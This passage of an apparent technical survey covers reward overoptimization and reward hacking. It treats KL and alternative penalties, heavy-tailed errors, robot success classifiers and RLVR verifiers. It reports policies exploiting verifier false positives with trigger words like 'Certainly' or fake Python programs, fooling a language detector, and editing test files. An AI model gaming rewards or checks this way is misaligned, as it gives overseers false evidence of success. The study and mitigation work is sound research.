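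For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. For the two larger proxies, statistical tests favored √(log M). The researchers repeated the test with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the originals. The fit was somewhat looser, at 95% to 96%, and log M did slightly better than √(log M) for the smallest proxy.

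The results clearly rule out growth as fast as √M. They distinguish less clearly between √(log M) and log M, partly because each fit used only ten training-set sizes. The larger training sets also covered more prompts, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more comparisons from that of more varied ones. The researchers didn't train any policies with reinforcement learning, but they got similar results when they reweighted the sampled answers to imitate the optimum under a KL penalty.

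Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the KL budget grow as log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is close to log n − 1, so n would grow in proportion to M. The rule doesn't give a value for n, because p is an idealized quantity that is hard to measure for a real dataset.

### Errors with heavy tails

A KL budget limits how much true reward a policy can gain, but it may not limit how much proxy reward the policy can gain from errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that this depends on how common very large errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

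e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ for every t > 0

Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed by this definition. Incomes and financial returns are common examples of heavy tails.

Kwa and colleagues proved that if the proxy reward of the reference policy's answers is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target M and any ε > 0, some policy has an expected proxy reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference policy below ε. Limiting the KL divergence therefore doesn't limit the expected proxy reward, however small the KL limit is.

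The proof constructs such a policy. It takes all answers with a proxy reward above a high threshold t and raises their total probability to c/t, which adds at least about c to the average. This costs roughly

(c/t) · log(1 / P(X > t))

in KL divergence. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost goes to zero as the threshold rises. The table gives the cost of adding about 5 to the average reward in this way.

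| Chance of a reward above t | t = 100 | t = 1,000 | t = 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| e^(−√t) (heavy tail) | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| e^(−t) (exponential) | 4.80 | 4.97 | 5.00 |
| Standard normal | 250 | 2,500 | 25,000 |

In the heavy-tailed case with t = 10,000, the policy gives an extreme answer one time in 2,000 and otherwise behaves as before. Its average proxy reward rises by 5, but its true reward hardly changes if the extreme scores come from errors. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They prove that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. They expect that ordinary training with a KL penalty would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence.

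#### Light tails and dependent errors

But the same paper proves that weakening the KL penalty raises the expected true reward without bound if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and if the true reward is light-tailed but has no upper limit. The theorem generalizes the case of normally distributed noise.

To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked approximately normal, and so did the smaller model's scores for random tokens. The larger model's scores for random tokens were harder to classify. Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences that the larger model scored highly. If a policy produced their highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time, its KL divergence would be over 13, but its average reward would rise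 by less than 0.03. The heavy-tail theorem describes a large gain in reward for a small KL divergence. The search found nothing close to that, although a better search might have found higher scores.

Light tails alone don't prevent overoptimization, because real errors probably aren't independent of quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward follows a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of quality, and both distributions are light-tailed. But the answers with the very highest proxy rewards almost all have a true reward between −1 and 1, because a large error is much more common than an equally large true reward.

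They suggest this kind of dependence explains the decline Gao and colleagues measured. Answers with large errors may have features that people dislike, so selecting for the error also selects for lower quality. The true reward still falls in the example with false positives, which has no heavy tail because every reward is either normal or at most 10.

### Other penalties

If the problem is that KL divergence charges too little for making rare answers common, another measure could charge more. The Rényi divergence of order a (for a > 1) is

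D_a(π ‖ π₀) = (1/(a − 1)) · log Σ_y π(y)^a · π₀(y)^(1−a)

The Rényi divergence of order a approaches KL divergence as a approaches 1. Higher orders give more weight to answers whose probability has grown by a large factor. For the heavy-tailed case in the last table, the divergence of order 2 is 4.0 at t = 100, 21 at t = 1,000 and 85 at t = 10,000. The KL divergence fell over the same range, so a limit on the Rényi divergence would exclude these policies even though a KL limit allows them.

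In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence keeps the gain in proxy reward finite for a broad family of heavy tails, including e^(−√t). They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on rewards they had made heavy-tailed by raising the scores to a power between 6 and 10 while keeping their signs. The score from a separate, stronger reward model rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but usually rose and then leveled off under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10.

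A second experiment used no such transformation. A policy learned to produce token sequences that exploit weaknesses of a reward model, and its rewards had a heavier upper tail under the KL penalty than under the Rényi penalties. The light tails that Kwa and colleagues observed in sampled text therefore may not last once a policy is optimized for high scores. But part of the Rényi penalties' advantage may come from their strength, because Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL divergence and the experiment used the same coefficient for both.

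*Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) addresses a different weakness. KL divergence ignores how similar two tokens are, so it can penalize replacing "big" with "large" as much as replacing it with an unrelated word. The paper's penalty uses a Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. Substitutions between similar tokens can then receive only a small penalty.

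#### Penalizing steep gains

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, penalize the squared size of the gradient instead of distance from the reference policy. The gradient measures how quickly the expected proxy reward changes as the policy's weights change, so the penalty steers training toward flat regions, where small changes to the policy barely affect that reward. They argue that the true reward should change gradually between similar answers, so a proxy reward that changes sharply between two such answers must be wrong about at least one of them.

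The table compares the gradient penalty with a KL penalty and with no penalty. For instruction following, it gives the share of answers that a language model preferred to reference answers. For math, it gives accuracy on grade-school problems.

| Task and source of the reward | Policy size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions, reward model | 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
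| Math, language model as judge | 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Math, fixed rule | 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |

The KL penalty helped when a learned model supplied the reward, especially in the second row, where the unpenalized policy learned to exploit the judge's errors and fell far below its starting accuracy of 37.5%. The penalty hurt when a fixed rule checked the answers, because the reward had less error to exploit and the penalty mainly slowed learning. Consistent with this, Ackermann and colleagues note that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the KL penalty for rule-based rewards, though the Kimi team kept it for stability.

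They also tested reference resets, which keep the KL penalty but periodically replace the reference policy with the current one. For a 1-billion-parameter model that summarizes Reddit posts, a gold reward model preferred the model's summaries to reference summaries 78.1% of the time with resets, up from 62.2%. Repeated resets have the same theoretical optimum as a single weaker penalty, but no fixed penalty strength matched their results, so the path of training also seems to matter. The researchers attribute the difference to flatter solutions, on which the reward model was more accurate.

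The mathematical argument assumes continuous actions, whereas language models choose among discrete tokens. It also covers only errors that appear as sharp peaks. Ackermann and colleagues point out that their penalty could encourage exploitation if the proxy reward has a region that is flat but wrong, though they didn't encounter one in their experiments. The drawer classifier might have such a region if it gives a high probability of "closed" whenever the robot's arm covers the lens, because moving the arm slightly wouldn't change the score.

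## False positives in classifiers used as rewards

A reward model can be accurate enough to train one policy and still mislead the next. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) reports this for agents that learned nine video games without seeing the score. An annotator compared pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long, and a reward model learned to predict which one the annotator would prefer. In most runs the annotator was a program that chose by game score, so the researchers could compare the learned reward with the true reward.

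The reward model and the agent trained together: after each round of play, the annotator compared clips of the agent's latest behavior, and the reward model trained on the new comparisons, up to 6,800 over a whole run. The researchers then froze the finished reward model from each game's most successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model had kept learning, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward rose steeply while the game score collapsed, because the new agent had found behavior that the reward model wrongly scored as good.

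The frozen reward model was trained on clips of an earlier agent's play, which may not have included anything like the new agent's behavior. When the reward model and the agent train together, the annotator sees an exploit once it becomes common and ranks it below better play, so the reward model learns to score it lower. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only with frozen reward models. With continued feedback, the game score sometimes dropped while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy, but these drops were temporary.

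Continued feedback can't correct errors in the judgments themselves. Human annotators tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This was meant to encourage exploration, but it produced rewards that trapped the agent in repetitive, useless behavior.

### Success classifiers for robots

Engineers often reward robots using a classifier like the drawer classifier described earlier. The reward for a camera image s is often log p(success | s), the logarithm of the classifier's probability of success. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) explain in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* that a policy can learn to reach states unlike those in the training images, where the classifier may wrongly report success. To rule this out in advance, an engineer would need examples of failure from every part of the space the robot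 might reach.

Their method instead has a person label images during training. At regular intervals, it picks one image from the robot's recent experience, asks the person whether it shows success, and retrains the classifier with the answer. Singh and colleagues got better results by picking the image with the highest probability of success than by picking the one the classifier was least sure about, which worked poorly. The policy is trained to reach states with high scores, so the errors it exploits are false positives, which occur only among images the classifier scores as successes. If the classifier is 99% sure that a view of the robot's own arm shows a closed drawer, picking the most uncertain images would miss that error.

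An earlier method, VICE (variational inverse control with events), doesn't ask the user for labels during training. It uses the states the policy visits as examples of failure, so an exploit's score falls once the policy visits it often. VICE also labels the policy's real successes as failures, and only the user's original examples of success counteract this. Singh and colleagues combined VICE with label queries and tested each version on a real robot arm, using 80 example images of success per task. The table gives success rates over 10 trials.

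| Task | Label queries | VICE with queries | Queries only | VICE only | Plain classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 75 | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

Each run lasted one and a half to four hours and included 6,200 to 25,000 steps, so the person labeled well under 1% of the images.

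The plain classifier's complete failure doesn't show that the policy exploited it, because a policy that gets no useful guidance also fails. In simulated versions of two harder tasks, opening a door and picking up a ball, most policies failed even when their reward was the true success signal. That signal has no false positives, but it doesn't reward the robot for getting closer to the goal.

### A classifier that rejects everything

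A classifier can also be so confident of failure that the policy has nothing to learn from. *MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a maze in which the agent starts in one corner and all the examples of success come from the opposite corner. A classifier trained to separate these examples from the states visited so far can put the boundary anywhere between them. If it gives every visited state a success probability close to zero, no step looks better than any other. Common ways of making the classifier less extreme, such as stopping its training early, can create rewards that lead the agent into a dead end.

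Their solution is a classifier that stays uncertain about states it has seen rarely. To score a state s, the method adds s to the training data twice, once labeled as a success and once as a failure, and fits the classifier separately each time. The reward is

r(s) = p₁ / (p₁ + p₀)

where p₁ is the probability of success according to the first fit, and p₀ is the probability of failure according to the second. If many similar states carry the label "failure", the first fit can't give s a high probability of success, so the reward is low. If nothing similar is in the data, both fits can match the added label, and the reward is close to 1/2. Fitting two classifiers for every state would take too long, so *MURAL* trains a network that can approximate each fit with a single update.

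If the classifier treats every state as unrelated to the others, the reward has an exact formula:

r(s) = (G + 1) / (N + G + 2)

where N is the number of times the policy has visited the state and G is the number of times it appears among the examples of success. For a state that isn't among those examples, the reward is 1/2 before the first visit, 1/10 after 8 visits and 1/100 after 98. The agent therefore has a reason to try new places and to leave them if they lead nowhere. A real classifier also generalizes between similar states, which gives higher rewards to states that resemble success. In seven simulated tasks, including mazes, robot arms and a robot hand, the method learned faster than VICE.

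This approach is designed to give unfamiliar states a higher reward than known failures. That is reasonable as long as each visit adds a failure label and lowers the reward. If the classifier were frozen, it would keep rewarding the policy for reaching unfamiliar states.

### Reward models for many robot tasks

Newer reward models take a video and a written instruction and score how well the robot followed the instruction, so they don't need a separate classifier for each task. In *ROBOREWARD*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained two such models to give scores from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Public robot datasets consist mostly of successes, so the researchers created failures by pairing successful videos with different instructions and by cutting videos short. When the smaller model was trained without these failures, its average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

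Lee and colleagues argue that a reward model's accuracy on held-out videos is a good predictor of its usefulness in training. In three simulated tasks, the correlation between the two was 0.83. They also trained policies on a real robot with three sources of reward and measured success over 20 trials. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics, had an average error of 0.91 points on their benchmark, compared with 0.67 for the larger RoboReward model.

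| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey | Open a drawer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human labels | 75% | 90% |

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) made more use of failures in *ROBOMETER*. The progress made in a failed attempt is hard to score, but the better of two attempts is often easy to identify, so their model, Robometer, learns from comparisons between videos as well as from progress scores. It uses more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. In their tests, policies trained with Robometer succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as those trained with the best alternative.

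### Opening the wrong drawer

All these comparisons measure how often the robot succeeds. In *CRITICHACK* (October 2026), Luo, Xu and colleagues also measured how it fails. They credit Liang and colleagues with showing that RoboReward gives high scores to attempts in which the robot acts on the wrong object, and they found the same error in Robometer.

In their main task, a simulated robot must open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer starts partly open. An attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the robot opens the upper drawer more than 20 mm further and fails to open the middle one. The researchers read these outcomes from the simulator, which the reward models had no access to. They took a policy that had never trained on a learned reward and trained it separately on each reward, for 5,040 attempts per run. As a control, they trained other copies on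 the simulator's record of whether the task was complete. They then tested some of the policies on a real robot arm, with 120 trials for each row with results.

| Reward used in training | Simulation: success | Simulation: wrong drawer | Robot: success | Robot: wrong drawer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (initial policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| True task completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
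| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | – | – |

Training on either learned reward increased both success and wrong-object failures, while training on true completion increased only success. Both increased in all five Robometer runs. With three more runs for each reward, the difference in wrong-object failures between Robometer and true completion was 8.3 percentage points, with a margin of 3.3. The task, starting policy and training method were the same, so the difference came from the reward. On the real robot, the difference was 14.2 points, with a margin of about 10.

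The researchers also tried Liang and colleagues' published training recipe, which uses progress scores and ends an attempt once Robometer detects success. Wrong-object failures rose by 11.1 points. In a related set of drawer attempts, this success detector had fired on 89% of wrong-object failures and 73% of real successes.

#### Why the usual checks passed

On the initial policy's attempts, the reward model Robometer was barely better than guessing at telling successes from wrong-object failures, with an AUROC of 0.54. It still passed the two checks an engineer would normally make. Its AUROC for separating successes from all failures on the same attempts was 0.85, and the success rate rose during training.

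The overall figure hides this because it is a weighted average. About 17% of the initial policy's failures involved the wrong drawer, and in the other 83% the robot mostly achieved little. Robometer separated that larger group from successes with an AUROC of about 0.91, so the overall figure is

0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85

The success rate rose because training replaced low-scoring failures with successes and wrong-object failures, which both scored high. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all attempts. Under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the probability of each attempt by e^(r/λ), so with a strong penalty, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the overall average, even if another outcome scores higher. If every attempt received the average score for its outcome, a penalty with λ = 0.5 would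 raise successes from 17% to 30% and wrong-object failures from 14% to 23%.

These findings are compatible with those of Lee and colleagues. A more accurate reward model may well produce more successes, as their correlation suggests, but neither number can be used to tell which failures became more common. The false positives in this task were also easy to find, since the initial policy already opened the wrong drawer in one attempt out of seven. The resulting videos look ordinary because they show a robot competently opening a drawer, so a novelty detector would probably accept them.

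#### Predicting which errors will grow

Luo and colleagues used the same reasoning to make predictions before training. In a second task, the robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a second cube nearby as a decoy. The initial policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so stacking the decoy competed with stacking the target. In one arrangement, Robometer gave an average score of 0.67 to stacking the decoy and 0.55 to stacking the target. The researchers predicted that wrong-object failures would increase there, and the rate rose from 20% to 69%. In two other arrangements, where they predicted no increase, these failures fell from 18% to zero and success reached 84% and 88%. One of these arrangements differed from the first only in having the two cubes swapped.

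The check requires only a few hundred attempts by the initial policy. Someone labels each outcome, the reward model scores it, and the engineer compares the average scores of wrong-object failures and the attempts they compete with. The prediction was correct in all nine studies that used the check, and in seven the researchers made it before training. However, the check covers only kinds of failure that the initial policy already produces and that someone has thought to label.

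Wrong-object failures increased steadily with KL divergence from the initial policy, so slower or gentler training wouldn't have solved the problem. The researchers instead changed the images that Robometer scored. After each simulated attempt, they put every object the instruction didn't mention back in its original place, rendered the video again, and scored the new version. Opening the upper drawer then received no reward. In simulation, wrong-object failures ended at 16.0% and success at 31.3%, almost the same as with true completion. On the real robot, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials. Rendering the video again without moving the objects back didn't help.

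This method needs a simulator that can move the objects back. The study covers two tasks, and the researchers tested only the drawer task on a real robot. As a more general remedy, they suggest that a reward model's training data include failures in which the robot performs the right action on the wrong object.

### Why false positives usually cost more than false negatives

A false negative is a good outcome that the classifier scores as bad. The robot experiments suggest that these errors matter less than false positives unless they cover everything the policy can do, as in the maze. Experiments with language models compare the two kinds of error more directly.

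Language models often train on tasks such as math and programming, where a verifier can check each answer and return a reward of 1 or 0. The verifier may be a simple program or another language model, and in either case it acts as a classifier with two classes. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. In a common version, the policy writes several answers to each question, and the training algorithm computes an advantage for each one:

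A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If four answers receive rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, even if a rewarded answer is wrong.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They began with a perfect verifier and added one kind of error at a time, so they always knew the true accuracy. Training with the perfect verifier raised accuracy from about 20% to 90%.

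| Error added to the verifier | What happened to true accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Flips some rewards at random | Rose more slowly |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Rose more slowly |
| Rejects all correct answers in English | Rose much more slowly |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the correct number | Stopped rising early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stopped rising early |
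| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Fell almost to zero |

The false negatives mostly just delayed learning, because the models could learn to avoid them. The verifier that rejected English at first rejected nearly every correct answer. Then one model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to fool the language detector by repeating certain English words. After that, only correct answers earned a reward, so the models could learn arithmetic as before. This works only if the policy can find correct answers that the verifier accepts, so the policy can't learn anything about a topic if the verifier rejects every answer on it.

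Training leads the policy toward false positives. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, almost every answer earned a reward after about 50 training steps. All the answers in a group then had the same reward, so their advantages were zero and the policy had little left to learn from.

#### From plateau to collapse

The word "python" lowered accuracy far more than "Certainly" did because it changed the rest of the answer. After opening with "Certainly!", the models usually reasoned about the sum as normal. To include "python", they wrote a fake program followed by an invented output. At the start of training, a serious attempt at the sum earned a reward about 20% of the time, while a fake program always did, so training replaced the attempts with fake programs. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives final accuracies of 85.6% with a perfect verifier,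 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python".

Egashira and colleagues measured how well each trigger goes together with correct answers. For a trigger t, the conditional advantage is

C(t) = the average of A*(y) over all answers y that contain t

where A* is the advantage that a perfect verifier would assign. A negative value means that answers containing the trigger are worse than average. The researchers repeated the experiment with many three-token sequences as triggers. Sequences that were common at the start and had a negative C(t) led to collapse, and common ones with a positive C(t) led to a plateau. Rare sequences with a negative C(t) usually became even rarer and did no harm, because the policy seldom produced them and correct answers earned the reward more often.

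The verifier's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes well. In one test, the researchers changed the verifier to accept approximate answers only on one side of the correct value. This removed half the false positives, but accuracy ended up lower than before, probably because the remaining errors trained the models to overestimate or underestimate.

Occasional access to a perfect verifier helped, much as label queries did for robots. In the experiments that had plateaued, using it at one step in ten restored most of the lost accuracy. Preventing the collapse required using it at every second step. Even then, the models usually kept using the rewarded trigger, but they learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

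### Whether training tolerates errors or amplifies them

The 2026 literature contains two accounts of how imperfect verifiers affect training. In the first, they do little harm, and any exploitation was already present in the model before training. In the second, training leads the model to outputs that the verifier misjudges, and these outputs become common. Both accounts have experimental support, and they disagree mostly because the studies used different kinds of verifier error.

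Random errors are the easier case. If a verifier accepts a fraction a of wrong answers and rejects a fraction b of correct ones, regardless of what the answers contain, the average reward of a correct answer exceeds that of a wrong one by

J = (1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

When the false positive and false negative rates are both 20%, correct answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones earn 0.2, so J, the difference, is 0.6. The policy still earns more by being correct, but the signal is weaker. It can't exploit the errors, because all wrong answers are equally likely to pass, however they are written.

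Gupta and Joshi report several results that suggest training can tolerate some incorrect rewards. In experiments by Lv and colleagues, a language model scored 75.9% on a math test when trained without reward errors and 72.0% when the rewards were reversed for 40% of the training questions. Another model in the same experiments, however, collapsed when 30% were reversed. Random false positives seem to be slightly worse than random false negatives. In programming experiments by Rad and colleagues, the final score was 20.8 without errors. With J = 0.3, it was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

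Systematic errors depend on what the answer contains, so a policy can learn to cause them if it can generate the content that triggers them. The survey describes a language model trained against a judge that tended to reward phrases that introduce reasoning. By the end of training, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs on math problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. By contrast, Zhang found that unit tests that accepted some incorrect programs inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but had almost no effect on accuracy in stricter tests.

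A trained classifier's errors are systematic in this sense, because a fixed network gives the same input the same score every time. They are also more often false positives, the harmful kind of error. According to the survey, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers on one set of math problems and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model used as a verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Experiments that reverse rewards at random are therefore weak evidence that a learned reward is safe to optimize.

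#### Errors shared between questions

Even systematic errors don't always grow. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied why in a setting small enough to calculate every probability exactly. A tiny transformer learned 64 multiplication problems with two-digit answers, and for each problem the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong one. The researchers kept the number of verifier errors fixed and varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

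In theory, the best policy under a KL penalty does not change the ratio of correct to wrong answers among those the classifier accepts. Both kinds of answer get a reward of 1, so the policy multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. This supports the first account, that exploitation comes from the original model. In practice, all the problems share one set of weights, so training on one problem also changes the answers to others.

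Suppose the model sometimes answers 99, which is never correct. If the verifier accepts 99 on only one of the 64 problems, training on the other 63 makes that answer less likely everywhere, including on the problem where it earns a reward. If the verifier accepts 99 on every problem, training never penalizes it. Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. After training, the share was 2.5% when each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, and 16% when the same wrong answer was accepted on every problem.

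The increase to 16% is within the margin of error, but with larger training steps the share rose by 60 percentage points. Sharing a wrong answer made almost no difference when each problem had its own copy of the network. The researchers also compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors from a verifier. Removing the error shared by all the problems led to 98.7% accuracy, while removing errors specific to single problems led to 90.9%. With larger training steps, this gap grew to 38 percentage points.

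Li, Pandey and Chen suggest that this could explain some of the conflicting results for language models. A faulty unit test usually accepts wrong programs for only one task, while a trick such as editing the test file works on every task. They offer this as a hypothesis because their network has only about 100,000 parameters and nobody has yet made the same measurements on a full-sized language model.

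### A high score for gibberish

A reward model's largest errors may be on text that no person would write. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested a reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark. They compared its scores on 100 prompts for GPT-5's answers, random tokens, and meaningless text optimized to score highly.

| Text | Average reward |
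| --- | --- |
| Random tokens | −3.4 |
| Answers by GPT-5 | +17.5 |
| Gibberish found by optimization | +43.8 |

All 800 optimized texts scored higher than the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt, by about 26 points on average. For a difference that large, the formula that converts two rewards into a predicted preference gives a probability of nearly 1 that a person would choose the optimized gibberish.

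Random tokens are also unlike anything in the training data, but the reward model correctly scored them far below real answers, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the result. An engineer who tested the model only on random text would conclude that it handles nonsense well. Image classifiers showed the same gap between random noise and noise found by search.

This result means that the reward model's highest scores are not evidence of quality, and that its benchmark rank gave no indication of the problem. It doesn't mean that a policy in ordinary training would end up writing gibberish, because the policy starts from fluent text and a KL penalty usually discourages it from moving far away.

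## A model's own confidence as its training signal

A model can also produce its own training signal, without a separate reward model or verifier, by treating its confident answers as correct. This allows training on any unlabeled data, but it strengthens confident errors as well as correct answers.

### Pseudo-labels

A classifier trains itself with pseudo-labels in four steps:

1. Train the classifier on the labeled examples.
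2. Let it predict a class for every unlabeled example.
3. Keep the predictions with a confidence above some threshold, such as 95%.
4. Treat these predictions as correct labels, train on them together with the original examples, and return to step 2.

Suppose the cat-dog classifier receives 1,000 unlabeled pictures, of which 900 show pets and 100 show airplanes. Its confidence passes the threshold on 800 of the pets, and 784 of those labels are correct. Its confidence also passes the threshold on 40 of the airplanes. The classifier then trains on 840 pseudo-labels, of which 56 are wrong, including 40 for airplanes. Good calibration on pets doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't ensure good calibration on airplanes.

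The errors persist because training on a wrong pseudo-label reinforces it. With two classes, each training step raises the labeled class's lead in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the classifier currently gives that class. If the classifier is 99% sure that a cat is a dog and a person labels it "cat", p is 0.01 and the push toward "cat" is proportional to 0.99. With the pseudo-label "dog", p is 0.99, which gives a much smaller push toward "dog", proportional to 0.01. Any correction has to come from other examples, through the weights they share.

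*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) traces today's methods to two older ones for classifiers: entropy minimization (2004), which rewards confident predictions on unlabeled data, and pseudo-labels (2013). Both assume that the boundary between classes runs through regions with few examples. In 2020, Arazo and colleagues described how networks fit their own wrong pseudo-labels and become more confident in them, a problem they called confirmation bias. They reduced it by blending training images and keeping some labeled examples in every batch. In 2018, Oliver, Odena and colleagues had found that adding unlabeled images from classes outside the labeled set could make a classifier less accurate than using none.

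### Labels by majority vote

A common pseudo-label for language models is the majority vote. The model writes several responses to a question, and the most common final answer becomes the label. Each response gets a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the label and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 40% of the time. In a vote over 15 samples, the label is right only if at least eight samples are right:

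Σ C(15, k) · 0.4^k · 0.6^(15−k), summed from k = 8 to 15, = 0.21

When a model's training labels come from a majority vote over its own samples, the vote favors whichever answer the model already prefers. Suppose there are two possible answers and the samples are independent. If the model is right 60% of the time, a vote over 15 samples gives the right label 79% of the time. If it is right only 40% of the time, the same vote gives the right label 21% of the time, and a vote over 101 samples does so only about 2% of the time.

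He and colleagues calculated how training then changes the probability p of the majority answer. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy for one round gives that answer a probability of

p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 1, the probability of a wrong answer that starts at 60% rises to 80%, 92% and 97% over three rounds. Real training moves only part of the way in each round. There is a proof that the probability tends to 1 under certain assumptions, one of which is that the majority answer never changes. The KL penalty doesn't stop the rise in this analysis because it applies to divergence from the latest policy in each round. If the reference were fixed at the original policy, the probability of the wrong answer would settle at 80%.

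Most math problems have many possible wrong answers, which makes the rewards more accurate than the labels. Suppose three of 16 answers share the same wrong result, one is right, and the other 12 each have a different wrong result. The label is wrong, but 12 of the 16 rewards are correct, because those 12 answers are wrong and get a 0. *TRUER* (2026) calls this a "lucky hit" effect. At the start of one training run reported by Gupta and Joshi, 37% of the labels and 92% of the rewards were correct.

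That 92% offers limited reassurance, because whenever the label is wrong, every rewarded answer is wrong too. The protection also weakens as the model's answers become more alike. In another run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the share of correct rewards fell from roughly 80% to 48% in about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising.

Some methods train a verifier on majority answers and use it to filter later labels. *TRUER* notes that a wrong consensus can carry over into the verifier. More generally, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it relies less on independent evidence.

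### Rewards for certainty

Voting needs final answers that a program can compare, which is difficult for essays or code. Other methods score a single answer by the model's confidence while generating it. At each position t, the model produces a probability distribution p_t over the tokens in its vocabulary and then picks a token y_t. He et al. tested four such rewards, along with majority vote, on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small language model, using about 17,000 math problems.

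| Reward | Formula | How training failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer is the most common one, otherwise 0 | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | average of KL(U ‖ p_t), where U gives every token the same probability | Gradual decline |
| Token entropy | average of −H(p_t), where H is the entropy | Repetition |
| Trajectory entropy | average of log p_t(y_t) | Repetition |
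| Probability | product of all p_t(y_t) | Very short answers |

The product of the token probabilities favors short answers because every additional token multiplies it by a number below 1. If each token has a probability of 0.99, an answer of 100 tokens scores 0.37 and one of 1,000 tokens scores 0.00004. Averaging the log-probabilities removes this penalty but rewards predictable padding. An answer of 100 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each has an average log-probability of −0.22. Adding 900 repetitive tokens with a probability of 0.999 each raises the average to −0.02 without improving the answer.

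Self-certainty is less intuitive, because it gives equal weight to every token in the vocabulary, including those the model would almost never write. With a vocabulary of four tokens, the probabilities (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) have a self-certainty of 2.1. If they change to (0.97, 0.0298, 0.0001, 0.0001), it rises to 4.1, even though the top token's probability is unchanged. Self-certainty also has no upper limit, whereas the two entropy rewards can't exceed zero.

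### Early gains, then collapse

In He and colleagues' experiments, training with majority vote at first matched or beat training with true labels on three sets of competition problems. Later, its reward kept rising while accuracy fell. They varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of answers per question, and nearly all settings eventually failed. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

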